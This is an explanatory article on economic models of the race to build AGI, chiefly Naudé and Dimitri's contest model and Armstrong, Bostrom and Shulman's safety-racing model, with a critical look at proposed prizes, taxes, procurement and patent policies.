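# Naudé and Dimitri's all-pay contest model of the race for AGI

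## AI races and contest theory before 2018

In 2018, the economists Wim Naudé of Maastricht University and Nicola Dimitri of the University of Siena asked how governments could steer a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine intelligence that can handle any problem a human can. They released *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* as a working paper that August, and the journal *AI and Society* published the final article online in April 2019 and in print in 2020. They modelled the race as a contest in which every team pays for its own research and only the winner collects a reward. Their equations represent AGI only as the one dominant AI application that wins. The paper combines the AI safety literature's concern that racing teams will neglect safety with the economics of contests, which is decades older.

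### Why a race might produce an unsafe AGI

The worry rests on the premises that nearly all of the reward goes to whoever finishes first and that safety work slows a team down. In *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, a column for general readers, Naudé and Dimitri expect the first AGI to give its owner a technology that dominates the world. If both premises are true, a careful team loses to a careless one, so even a team that would like to be careful has a reason for corner-cutting, which means spending less on safety to win the race.

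The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which imagines a team that needs six more months to design, install and test a control mechanism after the rest of its AI is working. A team with a two-year lead could take those six months and still finish first, but a team with a two-month lead would lose first place to a less careful rival. The same problem arises with precautions that make the finished system worse, for instance if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The danger therefore depends heavily on how close the race is. It also depends on the number of rivals, because a large field is more likely to include a team that will go ahead without safeguards.

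The argument has changed little since. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies it to the United States and China, and adds that a race would increase secrecy and make joint safety research harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism.

Naudé and Dimitri also followed Bostrom in dividing the dangers into two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions who gain power from such AI use it for the common good. Solving the control problem would not solve the political one, because a dictator could have a perfectly obedient AGI.

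Naudé and Dimitri hold that a race makes it harder both to control AI and to share its benefits. Bostrom was less sure about the second. A close race leaves less room for safety work, which hurts control, but it also makes it less likely that one developer gets far enough ahead to keep the benefits for itself. However, coordinating against later dangers may be harder when several owners have powerful AI. A policy that reduces the number of competitors could therefore help with control while concentrating power.

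### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the corner-cutting argument into a small mathematical model. The paper first appeared as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and a journal version followed in 2016.

Each of n teams has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s. The highest score wins, and there is always a winner. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

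A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to a rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium to work out what the teams would do. This is a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. John Nash proposed it in 1950, generalising an idea that, as Corchón notes in *The theory of contests*, Cournot put forward in 1838. An equilibrium may not be good for any of the teams. They might all prefer that everyone be careful, but each might still lose by being the only careful one.

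The easiest case to work by hand is full information, in which every team knows every team's capability. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up and enmity is at its maximum, e = 1. If the leader keeps its safety at 0.5, the runner-up can win by lowering its own to just under 0.2. That gives the runner-up nearly a 20% chance of a successful AI, whereas letting the leader win is worth nothing to it. The runner-up therefore lowers its safety, and the leader has to do the same to stay ahead. The undercutting stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.3, because the runner-up would then need a safety level below zero to get ahead. The leader still finishes first, with a 70% chance of disaster.

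The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams, e is the enmity between them, and s is the leader's safety. The runner-up can win with safety just under s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore lets the leader win when s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses safety of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. If the enmity is halved, the same lead of 0.3 supports safety of 0.6.

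The other two cases are private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and no information, where it does not know even that. Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard AI would be.

In both cases, the model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely. A large µ means that capability matters much more than skimping on safety. With no information, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the gain is εse/µ. The loss is ε/n, because the team would have won one time in n anyway and now does so a little less safely. Gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so teams choose lower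 safety when there are five of them than when there are two. With private information, a team of capability x chooses safety x/(en − e + 1) as long as that is below 1, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
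| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. The full-information figures at e = 1 follow from the leader's safety being equal to the gap between the top two teams, which averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. Risk is lowest when teams have no information, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Once teams have some information, more does not always increase the risk. At half enmity, full information is safer than private information.

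Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster in the model, but it can also lower it. With private information, enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, which makes skill count for far more than skimping on safety, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. Naudé and Dimitri concluded from the model that avoiding disaster depends crucially on reducing the number of teams, which is right for most of the model but not for cases like this one.

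The percentages probably deserve very little weight, because each point of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one point, µ is hard to tie to anything measurable, and each team chooses its safety level only once. The direction of the effects is more believable than their size. It also matters that every team gets zero in a disaster, which, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, amounts to assuming that a disaster hurts all the firms equally. A team in the model cuts corners even though it would suffer as much as anyone from a disaster.

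There is little evidence on how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

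The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. An exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent had done so. Players who were ahead also tended to be more careful than players who were behind, but this effect was statistically weaker and depended on which variables were in the regression. The pattern looks much like the undercutting in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it was found after the fact, and the risk in the experiment fell on the player who took it rather than on everyone.

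### Contests in which everyone pays

In economics, a contest is a competition in which contenders spend money or effort to improve their chance of winning a prize. This spending is a sunk cost, which they cannot recover whether they win or lose. Corchón's examples include lawsuits, lobbying, wars and bids to host the Olympic Games. A formula called the contest success function converts everyone's spending into chances of winning, and a model's results depend a good deal on which function the modeller picks.

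In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins outright and every bidder pays their bid. If two bidders each value the prize at 100 and bid 60 and 50, the first gains 40 and the second loses 50. In an ordinary auction, the second would pay nothing. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries's *The all-pay auction with complete information* (1996) mentions research and development races among the standard uses of the all-pay auction.

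In equilibrium, the bidders in this auction choose their bids at random, because no pair of fixed bids is stable. If the bids are 50 and 60, the loser would rather have bid 61 or nothing. If the loser bids nothing, the winner would rather have bid 1, but a bid of 2 would then beat it. When both bidders value the prize at 100, each is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 100, and each breaks even on average.

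In the standard two-player all-pay auction, both players compete even when one is stronger. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the first bidder and 80 to the second. By the result Baye and colleagues report, the first bids at random between 0 and 80. The second bids zero 20% of the time and otherwise also bids at random between 0 and 80. The stronger bidder expects to gain 20 and the weaker one to break even.

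In the contest that the economist Gordon Tullock described in 1980, spending more improves a contender's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. The simplest form works like a lottery in which each unit of spending buys one ticket, so a contender's chance of winning equals its share of all the spending. If one contender spends 30 and the other 10, their chances are 75% and 25%.

Here contenders can each spend a fixed amount in equilibrium. For two equal contenders and a prize of 100, Corchón's formula gives 25 each. If one spends 25, the other expects a profit of 25 from spending the same, about 23 from spending 35, and 22.5 from spending 15. With five equal contenders, each spends 16, and total spending rises from 50 to 80. If the prize is worth 100 to one of two contenders and 80 to the other, the first spends about 25 and the second cuts back to about 20 but does not drop out.

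One formula covers both Tullock's lottery and the all-pay auction. Each contender's chance of winning is its spending raised to a power r, divided by the sum of all contenders' spending, each raised to r. At r = 1 this is the lottery, and a contender who spends 30 against a rival's 10 wins 75% of the time. At r = 2 the same contender wins 90% of the time. As r grows without limit, the bigger spender becomes certain to win, which is the all-pay auction. The success function in Naudé and Dimitri's model is related to Tullock's lottery, though their name for the model, an all-pay contest, could easily suggest the auction.

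Laboratory experiments support contest theory's predictions about what raises or lowers effort more than its predictions about how much effort people make. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that average effort across 30 lottery-contest experiments was 72% above the Nash equilibrium, and that participants in some experiments lost money on average. This seems to be partly because people like winning for its own sake. Those who spend effort in a contest with no prize also spend more when there is one. As the theory predicts, though, total effort rises with the size of the prize and the number of contenders, and weaker players cut back against stronger ones. A theory in which AI teams stop spending at the exact point where the race becomes unprofitable may therefore correctly predict whether a change raises or lowers spending, but not how much teams spend.

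### What sets the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, building trust between nations and groups, and directing research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. But their model takes the number of teams as given and assigns capability by chance. Racing costs nothing in the model, so no team has a reason to stay out, and there is no budget, price or tax that a government could adjust.

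To address this gap, Naudé and Dimitri asked what determines how many teams compete and how a government could change that number. Contest theory suited the question because a contender has to decide whether the prize is worth the expense. However, contenders in the standard contest choose only how much to spend, and teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model likewise don't choose how safe to be. Safety enters only through their tax proposal, in which the government scores the winning AGI for its friendliness.

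## The 2018–2020 model: who enters the race and how much they spend

Naudé and Dimitri begin with two teams. Each team decides how much research effort to invest, and the two investments together determine each team's chance of building the dominant AGI. For team 1 the chance is

p₁ = a₁x₁ / (b₁ + x₁ + x₂)

and the formula for team 2 is the same with the numbers swapped. Here x₁ and x₂ are the teams' investments. The ceiling a₁, which lies between 0 and 1, is the highest chance of success that team 1's technology and know-how allow, however much it invests. The difficulty b₁ is zero or more, and it keeps team 1 below its ceiling even when it has no rival. Each team also has a unit cost c, the price it pays for one unit of investment (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used the same letter for capability). Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so c is a fraction of the prize.

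If a = 1 and b = 0 for both teams, the contest is Tullock's lottery, and somebody always wins. With a lower ceiling or a positive difficulty, the teams' chances of winning add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that nobody builds an AGI. Contests that may have no winner are an established variant in contest theory, and Blavatskyy (2010) set out the axioms behind them in *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw*.

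Suppose team 1 has a = 0.4, b = 2 and c = 0.05, and team 2 is slightly weaker, with a = 0.35 and the same b and c. If each invests 2 units, team 1 has about a 13% chance of winning (0.4 × 2/6) and team 2 has about a 12% chance. There is a 75% chance that neither succeeds.

### Investing up to the break-even point

Each team in Naudé and Dimitri's model maximises its chance of winning, subject to the break-even constraint that it must not expect to lose money. Much of what follows depends on this assumption. Economists usually assume instead that a firm maximises its expected profit, which for team 1 would be p₁ − c₁x₁.

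Investing more always improves a team's chance, so team 1 keeps investing until the constraint stops it. It breaks even as long as a₁x₁/(b₁ + x₁ + x₂) is at least c₁x₁. Dividing both sides by x₁ and rearranging gives

x₁ + x₂ ≤ a₁/c₁ − b₁

The right-hand side is the competition coefficient, ρ₁. It limits the total investment of both teams and not just team 1's own, because every unit a rival invests makes team 1's units less effective. Team 1's best response is therefore to invest ρ₁ − x₂, or nothing if team 2 is already investing ρ₁ or more. (The 2018 working paper misprints the formulas for expected profit and for team 1's best response, and the published article corrects them.)

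In the example, ρ₁ = 0.4/0.05 − 2 = 6 and ρ₂ = 0.35/0.05 − 2 = 5. The size of the prize affects these values only through the unit cost, which is expressed as a fraction of the prize. If the prize doubled, the unit cost would halve to 0.025, and ρ₁ would rise from 6 to 14.

### Why only the highest coefficient enters

The two teams cannot both be investing in equilibrium here, because team 1 would want the total to be 6 and team 2 would want it to be 5. Suppose team 2 starts by investing 5. Team 1 adds 1 to bring the total to 6, so team 2 now expects a loss and cuts back to 4. Team 1 then raises its investment to 2, team 2 cuts back to 3, and so on until team 1 is investing 6 and team 2 nothing. Neither has a reason to change after that.

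In the main case of Naudé and Dimitri's Proposition 1, the team with the higher ρ invests exactly ρ, if that is above zero, and the other stays out. If neither team has a ρ above zero, neither enters. Team 1 in the example wins with probability 0.4 × 6/8 = 0.30 and pays 0.05 × 6 = 0.30, so its expected profit is zero. In general, the lone entrant wins with probability a − bc. Team 2 stays out even though it could have broken even on its own by investing 5, with a 25% chance of winning.

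The team with the highest ρ is not always the one most likely to succeed. If team 2's unit cost fell to 0.04, its ρ would be 6.75 and it would replace team 1 entirely. The chance that anyone builds an AGI would then fall, because team 2's chance of success would be 27%, compared with team 1's 30%.

If both teams have the same ρ, any division of the total between them is an equilibrium. Two teams with a ρ of 6 could invest 3 each, or 1 and 5, or 6 and 0. Naudé and Dimitri write that tied teams both participate, but under their proposition one team can also invest the whole total and the other nothing.

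Corollary 1 extends the result to any number of teams. If k teams tie for the highest ρ, their investments add up to ρ in equilibrium and all other teams invest nothing. Anywhere from one to k teams can then be active, and the model gives no reason to expect one number over another. If the tied teams also have the same a, b and c, the chance that somebody succeeds is a − bc regardless of how many are active.

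All of this assumes that every team knows its rivals' ceilings, difficulties and costs, and can therefore predict what they will invest. If team 2 wrongly expected team 1 to invest only 2, for example, it would invest 3, while team 1 would still invest 6. Both would then lose on average, about 0.08 for team 1 and 0.05 for team 2.

### When the stronger team wants a profit

Naudé and Dimitri then change the goal of the stronger team and leave the weaker one as it was. Team 1 now maximises expected profit, so it stops investing when one more unit would add less to its chance of winning than it costs. Setting the two equal gives

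x₁ = √((a₁/c₁)(b₁ + x₂)) − (b₁ + x₂)

With no rival, team 1 would invest √(8 × 2) − 2 = 2, giving it a 20% chance of winning and an expected profit of 0.10. But team 2 can break even as long as total investment is at most 5, so it now enters.

Team 2 invests until the total is 5, which makes b₁ + x₁ + x₂ equal to 7. Team 1's rule then requires 7 = √(8(2 + x₂)), so x₂ = 4.125 and x₁ = 0.875. Team 2, the weaker team, invests almost five times as much as Team 1 and is about four times as likely to win (20.6% against 5%). Team 1's expected profit drops to about 0.006.

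Under the general rule in Proposition 2, the weaker team enters if its ρ is higher than what the stronger team would invest alone, which is 2 in the example. Team 2 would stay out only if its ceiling were 0.2 (half of team 1's) or lower. The stronger team leaves room for others because a team seeking profit invests less than one seeking victory.

The paper's literature section reverses this result, stating that there would be more competitors if the most competitive firm maximised its chance of success rather than its profit. The proposition shows that there would be fewer, and the paper's conclusion states this correctly.

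If both teams maximise profit, Naudé and Dimitri's equations imply that both enter, with team 1 investing about 1.83 and team 2 about 1.35, though Naudé and Dimitri did not work out this case themselves. If only the weaker team maximises profit, it still stays out.

| What the teams maximise | Team 1 invests | Team 2 invests | Team 1 wins | Team 2 wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both: chance of winning | 6 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
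| Team 1: profit; team 2: chance of winning | 0.875 | 4.125 | 5% | 20.6% | 74.4% |
| Both: profit | 1.83 | 1.35 | 14.1% | 9.1% | 76.8% |

So only one team enters because of what the stronger team wants. With ordinary profit-seeking firms, the same equations produce a race between two teams of fairly similar size.

The model is also static. The teams choose once and simultaneously, so none can pull ahead, learn how hard the problem is or react to a rival. If a profit-seeking team 1 could instead commit first, against a team 2 that maximises its chance of winning, team 1 would do best to invest 5, just enough to keep team 2 out. Its expected profit would be about 0.036 rather than 0.006. Only one team would enter again, this time because the leader profits from deterring its rival.

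### What a laboratory maximises

The economics of sport has the same contrast between goals. In *Social Welfare in Sports Leagues with Profit-Maximizing and/or Win-Maximizing Clubs*, Dietl, Lang and Werner describe win-maximising clubs as spending as much on players as they can without making a loss, while profit-maximising clubs care about winning only as far as it is profitable. The paper links a club's goal to its ownership. Real Madrid and Barcelona belong to their members and so probably maximise wins, while Manchester United, which the Glazer family owned, may well have maximised profit.

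By analogy, maximising the chance of winning would suit a state project, a non-profit laboratory or a company whose founders control it and want above all to be first. It would suit a company with outside shareholders less well, because they expect a return, and team 1 in the example, which maximises its chance of winning, spends the entire expected value of the prize trying to win it. Naudé and Dimitri also mention a motive other than money, an almost religious belief in technology as humanity's saviour.

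The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, found in its *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* that corporate projects seldom named profit as a goal. It warned that many presumably seek profit anyway, so a project's stated goals don't settle whether it is seeking profit.

The lone-entrant result can hold even if the leading laboratory cares about profit. Suppose team 1 maximises a weighted average of its chance of winning and its expected profit. With weights of 0.7 on winning and 0.3 on profit, it would invest about 5.3 by itself, which is more than 5, so team 2 still could not break even. With equal weights, team 1 would invest about 3.7 by itself, and team 2 would enter. Team 2's decision changes when the weight on profit is about a third. Proposition 1 therefore seems a reasonable description of a leader that cares mostly about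 winning, although the exact threshold depends on how close the rival is.

### From one entrant to half a dozen

Naudé and Dimitri infer from Proposition 1 that, because AGI is so hard to achieve, the number of competing teams will probably never be very large. They put the number of serious contenders at about half a dozen.

The figure of half a dozen is better read as the two economists' own estimate of the industry in 2018 than as a result of the model, which predicts a single entrant unless there is a tie. For six companies to race at once, they would all need exactly the same ρ, despite having different staff, technology and costs. If the estimate was right, it counts against a literal reading of Proposition 1.

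Difficulty also doesn't have the effect Naudé and Dimitri want. Raising b for every team lowers every ρ by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. If b goes from 2 to 4 in the example, the coefficients become 4 and 3. Team 1 remains the only entrant until b reaches 8, when nobody enters.

Greater difficulty can push weaker teams out of the race if the stronger team maximises profit. Team 2 then drops out once b reaches 6.125, although it could still break even if it were the only team. But difficulty does not limit the number of equally good teams. With b back at 2, six profit-seeking teams identical to team 1 would all enter and invest about 0.84 each, and twenty would all enter and invest about 0.29 each. The model has no fixed cost of entry, such as a minimum size for a useful computing cluster, to stop a team from joining on a very small scale.

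As evidence, Naudé and Dimitri cite US patent applications in fields such as machine learning, which they describe as dominated by Amazon, IBM and Google. But their source, *Some Facts of High-Tech Patenting* (Webb, Short and colleagues, 2018), ranks Microsoft first by granted machine-learning patents filed from 2000 to 2015. Microsoft had 153, plus 53 under its licensing company, nearly as many as IBM (117), Google (66) and Amazon (37) together. Amazon isn't in the top ten for neural networks.

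The larger problem is that these patents are weak evidence of who could build an AGI. Webb and colleagues counted a patent as machine learning if its title or abstract contained one of a few phrases, such as "supervised learning" or "support vector machine". Their top ten includes the security company Symantec and a firm called Health Discovery, neither of which was an obvious contender for AGI. They also found that patentees were more varied in newer technologies, and that newcomers accounted for most of the growth in machine-learning patents since the 1970s and 1980s, which suggests that the field was not closed to new entrants. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledged in a footnote that the patent figures leave out Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba.

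Baum (2017) had already made a more direct count in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which identified 45 active AGI projects. With better search methods, GCRI later revised the 2017 figure to 70 and found 72 projects in 37 countries in 2020. These are lower bounds, because both surveys relied on published information.

The counts of seventy projects and half a dozen serious contenders could both be right. The largest project in 2020 had more than 100 times as many people as the smallest, and many academic projects aimed to advance knowledge rather than beat anyone. Still, the model does not easily explain why so many small teams kept going, because under Proposition 1 a team that cannot match the leader's ρ invests nothing. If profit-seeking is common, a leader with many smaller rivals is much less surprising.

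### No team chooses how safe to be

The equations don't include safety. A team chooses only its spending, x, and the winner receives 1 whether its AGI is friendly or disastrous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety but not their spending, so neither model can show how a team would divide a budget between getting ahead and safety.

Naudé and Dimitri's argument that a small number of teams makes the control problem easier relies on Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams usually add to the danger. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge this in the introduction to their working paper, where they call a small field "a positive conclusion" because control becomes harder as more teams compete. Their own model shows only that fewer teams may enter. Armstrong and colleagues' finding also has exceptions when teams know only their own capability.

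The two models don't combine well even where that finding holds. Armstrong and colleagues' teams cut corners because a rival might overtake them, so a lone entrant would have no reason to do so. Several teams enter Naudé and Dimitri's race only if they are exactly tied on ρ. If the tie also means they are about equally capable, they would be in the worst position under full information, where a lead of zero gives a safety level of zero. In that case, the combined model implies complete safety with a lone entrant and none with a tie, and the number of teams matters much less than how evenly matched they are.

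Even the only team in the race may have to limit its safety work to stay ahead. Suppose that safety work raises the cost of each unit of useful research, an assumption that goes beyond both models. If team 1's unit cost rose from 0.05 to 0.06, its ρ would fall from 6 to about 4.7. Team 2, whose ρ is 5, would then take over the race if it did no such work. Team 1 could absorb a cost increase of about 14% before losing its place to team 2, but only about 7% against a rival with a ρ of 5.5. An outside observer would see just one team in the race in both cases.

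## The policy proposals of 2018–2021: second prizes, taxes, procurement and patents

Naudé and Dimitri dismissed a ban on AGI research as infeasible and looked for ways to change what teams could expect to earn from such research. They proposed second prizes, public procurement, a tax and changes to patent law. Only the second prize and the tax appear in their equations. They argued for procurement and patent reform in words, and modelled procurement separately in 2021.

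### A second prize for a lesser AI

A second prize is a reward for an AI that is advanced but not dominant. A government might provide one, or the market might, because a failed attempt at AGI can still leave a firm with something to sell. The prize is worth α, a fraction of the value of AGI. A team's chance of winning it follows the same formula as its chance of building AGI, except that the ceiling a is replaced by a higher one, d. Both teams can win the second prize, but a team that builds AGI gets only the main prize.

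A team's expected winnings are now (a + αd) × x/(b + x₁ + x₂), so it invests as if its ceiling had risen from a to a + αd. Corollary 2 is Proposition 1 with a replaced by a + αd.

If α = 0.4 and d = 0.5 for both teams in the running example, team 1's competition coefficient rises from 6 to 0.6/0.05 − 2 = 10, and team 2's rises from 5 to 9. Team 1 still races alone, but it now invests 10. The prize doesn't improve its technology, so the ceiling on its chance of building AGI stays at 0.4. Its actual chance rises from 30% to 0.4 × 10/12, or 33.3%. Team 1 also has a 41.7% chance of winning the second prize, so the government's expected payment is about a sixth of the value of an AGI.

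The working paper's equation (16) would give a 50% chance of AGI here, but that figure is the expected value of the two prizes together. Because of this error, Naudé and Dimitri also concluded that AGI can be more likely than the second prize, which is impossible when d is higher than a.

They also give two incompatible accounts of how the prize affects the number of teams. Their policy section suggests that fewer teams might be able to afford the race, while their conclusion suggests that more would join. Corollary 2 implies that the number would not change unless the race were so difficult that nobody would enter without the prize. If b were 8, for example, team 1's coefficient would be zero without the prize and 4 with it, so the government would have started the race by offering the prize.

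It is hard to see how a prize that makes AGI more likely would reduce the danger. If half of all possible AGIs were unfriendly, the chance of an unfriendly AGI would be 15% without the prize. The prize would reduce that chance only if the unfriendly share fell below 45%.

In 2018, Naudé and Dimitri argued that more investment means better research, and told general readers that it would improve the quality of the AGI. They dropped the claim about quality from the abstract and conclusion of the published article, but still recommended the second prize as a way to make teams invest more in a friendly AGI. In both versions, they warn that the prize makes public control more urgent.

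The equations do not connect investment to friendliness. The prize may even leave the leader less room for safety work, because it adds the same amount to both teams' ceilings, which makes them more alike. With the prize, team 1 could absorb a cost increase of only about 9% before team 2 replaced it, down from 14% without it.

Naudé gave a different argument in a 2019 article for The Conversation, republished by the World Economic Forum as *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI*. He wrote that few groups would compete, so governments should worry more about how intensely they compete than about reducing their number. If a government offered to buy a "less-than-best" super-AI, the race would no longer be winner-takes-all, and teams would have more reason to cooperate.

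Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model offers a better argument for the second prize. In that model, a payment to the loser would work much like lower enmity, and halving enmity can double the leader's safety. But this argument requires a losing team. Under Naudé and Dimitri's Corollary 2, only one team normally invests, so the prize goes to a leader that has fallen short, not to a runner-up.

### A tax on unfriendly AGI

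The tax would fall on the team that builds the dominant AGI. A government would score the AGI on a friendliness index, f, from 0 (least desirable) to 1 (most desirable), and set the tax rate at t = 1 − f. The tax would therefore range from nothing for the most desirable AGI to the AGI's entire value for the least desirable.

The winner keeps a fraction 1 − t, so a team's coefficient becomes (1 − t)a/c − b. With a 50% tax on both teams, team 1's coefficient falls from 6 to 2 and team 2's falls to 1.5. Team 1 then invests 2 and has a 20% chance of success. A team gives up once the tax reaches 1 − bc/a, which is 75% for team 1 and about 71% for team 2.

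The tax therefore has the opposite effect to the second prize. Naudé and Dimitri recognised that a tax is equivalent to a negative second prize, but their advice still combines the two. Suppose the government introduces both the 50% tax and the second prize described above, and does not tax the prize. The tax lowers team 1's effective ceiling by 0.2 and the prize raises it by the same amount, so team 1 invests 6 and has a 30% chance of building AGI, as it would if the government had done nothing. The government expects to collect 0.15 in tax and pay out 0.15 in prizes.

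The combination does change team 2's coefficient, which is now 5.5 instead of 5. This makes team 1's lead smaller, and a cost increase of more than about 7% would eliminate it.

The tax looks more useful if the teams would build AGIs of different friendliness. Suppose the government expects to tax team 1 at 25% and team 2 not at all. Team 1's coefficient falls to 4, so team 2 enters instead, investing 5 for a 25% chance of success. Any tax above 12.5% on team 1 alone would be enough. With equal difficulty and unit cost, the team with the highest f × a enters, so the tax can lead a friendlier team to enter instead of a slightly more capable one. Naudé and Dimitri do not make this argument, although it is probably the best one for their tax.

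A second prize can select a team in the same way if the government restricts it to friendly designs. Naudé and Dimitri came close to this by recommending a high tax on an unfriendly AGI together with public procurement of a friendly one. The tax and procurement work against each other when both apply equally to every team, but not when the tax penalises only the unfriendly team and procurement rewards only the friendly one.

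| Policy | Team 1's coefficient | Team 2's coefficient | Who enters | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | Team 1 | 30% |
| Second prize for both | 10 | 9 | Team 1 | 33.3% |
| 50% tax on both | 2 | 1.5 | Team 1 | 20% |
| 50% tax and second prize for both | 6 | 5.5 | Team 1 | 30% |
| 25% tax on team 1 only | 4 | 5 | Team 2 | 25% |
| 25% tax on team 1, second prize for team 2 | 4 | 9 | Team 2 | 28.6% |

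Teams in the model cannot choose how friendly their AGI is, but suppose team 1 could raise f from 0.5 to 0.75 by accepting a unit cost of 0.06 instead of 0.05. Under the tax, its coefficient would rise from 2 to 3, so it would gain by making its AGI friendlier. Without the tax, the same change would only make it less competitive.

These results depend on the government being able to measure f and on teams being able to predict their scores before they invest. Naudé and Dimitri warn that an AGI may appear friendly without being so. A tax like this rewards a team for making its AGI look safe, which may be cheaper than making it safe. If team 1's AGI deserved a score of 0.5 but could pass for 0.9, the team's coefficient would be 5.2 instead of 2, and it would stay ahead of a perfectly friendly team 2.

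The tax may also be impossible to collect. A disaster could leave no government to collect it, and the owner of a world-dominating technology could refuse to pay. If teams thought a 50% tax had only an even chance of being enforceable, they would treat it as a 25% tax, and the chance of AGI would be about 27% instead of 20%. In his 2019 article, Naudé argued that firms would avoid cutting corners for fear of losing their AGI to the state, but they would fear this only if they expected the state to be able to take it.

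Naudé and Dimitri acknowledged in the published article that a tax on AGI would also be hard to apply across borders. Governments already struggle to tax ordinary firms because of tax havens, loopholes and competition between countries, so an AGI tax would eventually need global coordination. They thought this was perhaps not an acute problem in the short term, because only a handful of countries did most of the advanced research.

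Even a handful of countries may be too many to coordinate on a tax. If team 1 and team 2 were in different countries, a tax of more than 12.5% in team 1's country alone would move the race to the other country. This also weakens Naudé's claim in the World Economic Forum article that one country or region, such as the EU, could in theory bear the cost and effort of dealing with super-AI for everyone's benefit. A region acting alone could use a prize more easily than a tax. A second prize open only to team 2, and worth just over a tenth as much as an AGI, would put team 2 ahead of team 1.

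The patent proposal is much less developed. Naudé and Dimitri wanted to amend patent law to make the race less risky, but did not specify the amendment and left the modelling to later work. If an AGI produced inventions and its owner could patent them, being first would be worth even more. Naudé and Dimitri expected patent protection to attract more teams, but in their equations a larger reward makes the leading team invest more and does not bring in a second one. For example, if patents doubled the value of winning, team 1's chance of success would rise from 30% to 35%. Removing patent protection would work like a tax, without requiring anyone to measure friendliness. It would do little, though, if the owner could keep the AGI's inventions secret, or if AGI turned out not to be very inventive, as some sceptics cited by Naudé and Dimitri expected.

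### Buying a friendly AGI

Naudé and Dimitri proposed public procurement as a practical way to offer a second prize. A government that buys an AI can set conditions on its design, and they took several such conditions from the philosopher David Chalmers. Some apply to the AI itself, such as limiting its autonomy or not giving it goals of its own. Others concern its relationship with people. A buyer might favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them, or require developers to keep an AGI in a virtual world at first, although Chalmers thought this isolation might be impossible to guarantee. Naudé and Dimitri also wanted governments to buy complementary technologies, including ones that enhance human intelligence.

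These are aims more than specifications. A contract can require an AGI not to have its own goals, but somebody still has to know how to build such a system and how to check that it complies. Procurement could pay for research into both questions, which a tax cannot do.

For the procedure, Naudé and Dimitri pointed to pre-commercial procurement, an EU method for buying research and prototypes of products that do not yet exist. The European Commission's *Pre-commercial Procurement* (2007) divides the work into three phases: designing a solution, building a prototype and developing a small number of test products. The public buyer evaluates the results after each phase and keeps only the best suppliers. In the Commission's example, five companies start, three build prototypes and two reach the final phase.

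The buyer and the companies share the risks and benefits. The companies normally keep the patents and other intellectual property, and in return the buyer pays a lower price and receives some rights to use the results. According to the European Commission's web page *Pre-Commercial Procurement*, buyers can also require companies to do most of the work in EU member states or associated countries. To buy the finished product in quantity, a government has to hold a separate competition, which companies outside the original group can enter.

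Pre-commercial procurement suits a hospital robot better than an AGI. It separates research from deployment, which makes sense when a prototype is worth much less than a factory's output. But a company that reached the final phase with a working AGI might already have won the race, and it would keep the intellectual property.

Naudé and Dimitri valued procurement because it could coordinate the search for AGI and avoid excess competition. The European Commission, however, designed its procurement procedure to encourage competition, and recommends keeping at least two companies until the end. The EU's newer innovation partnership, which Naudé and Dimitri also mention, fits their aim better because it allows a public body to work with the selected companies on both development and the final purchase.

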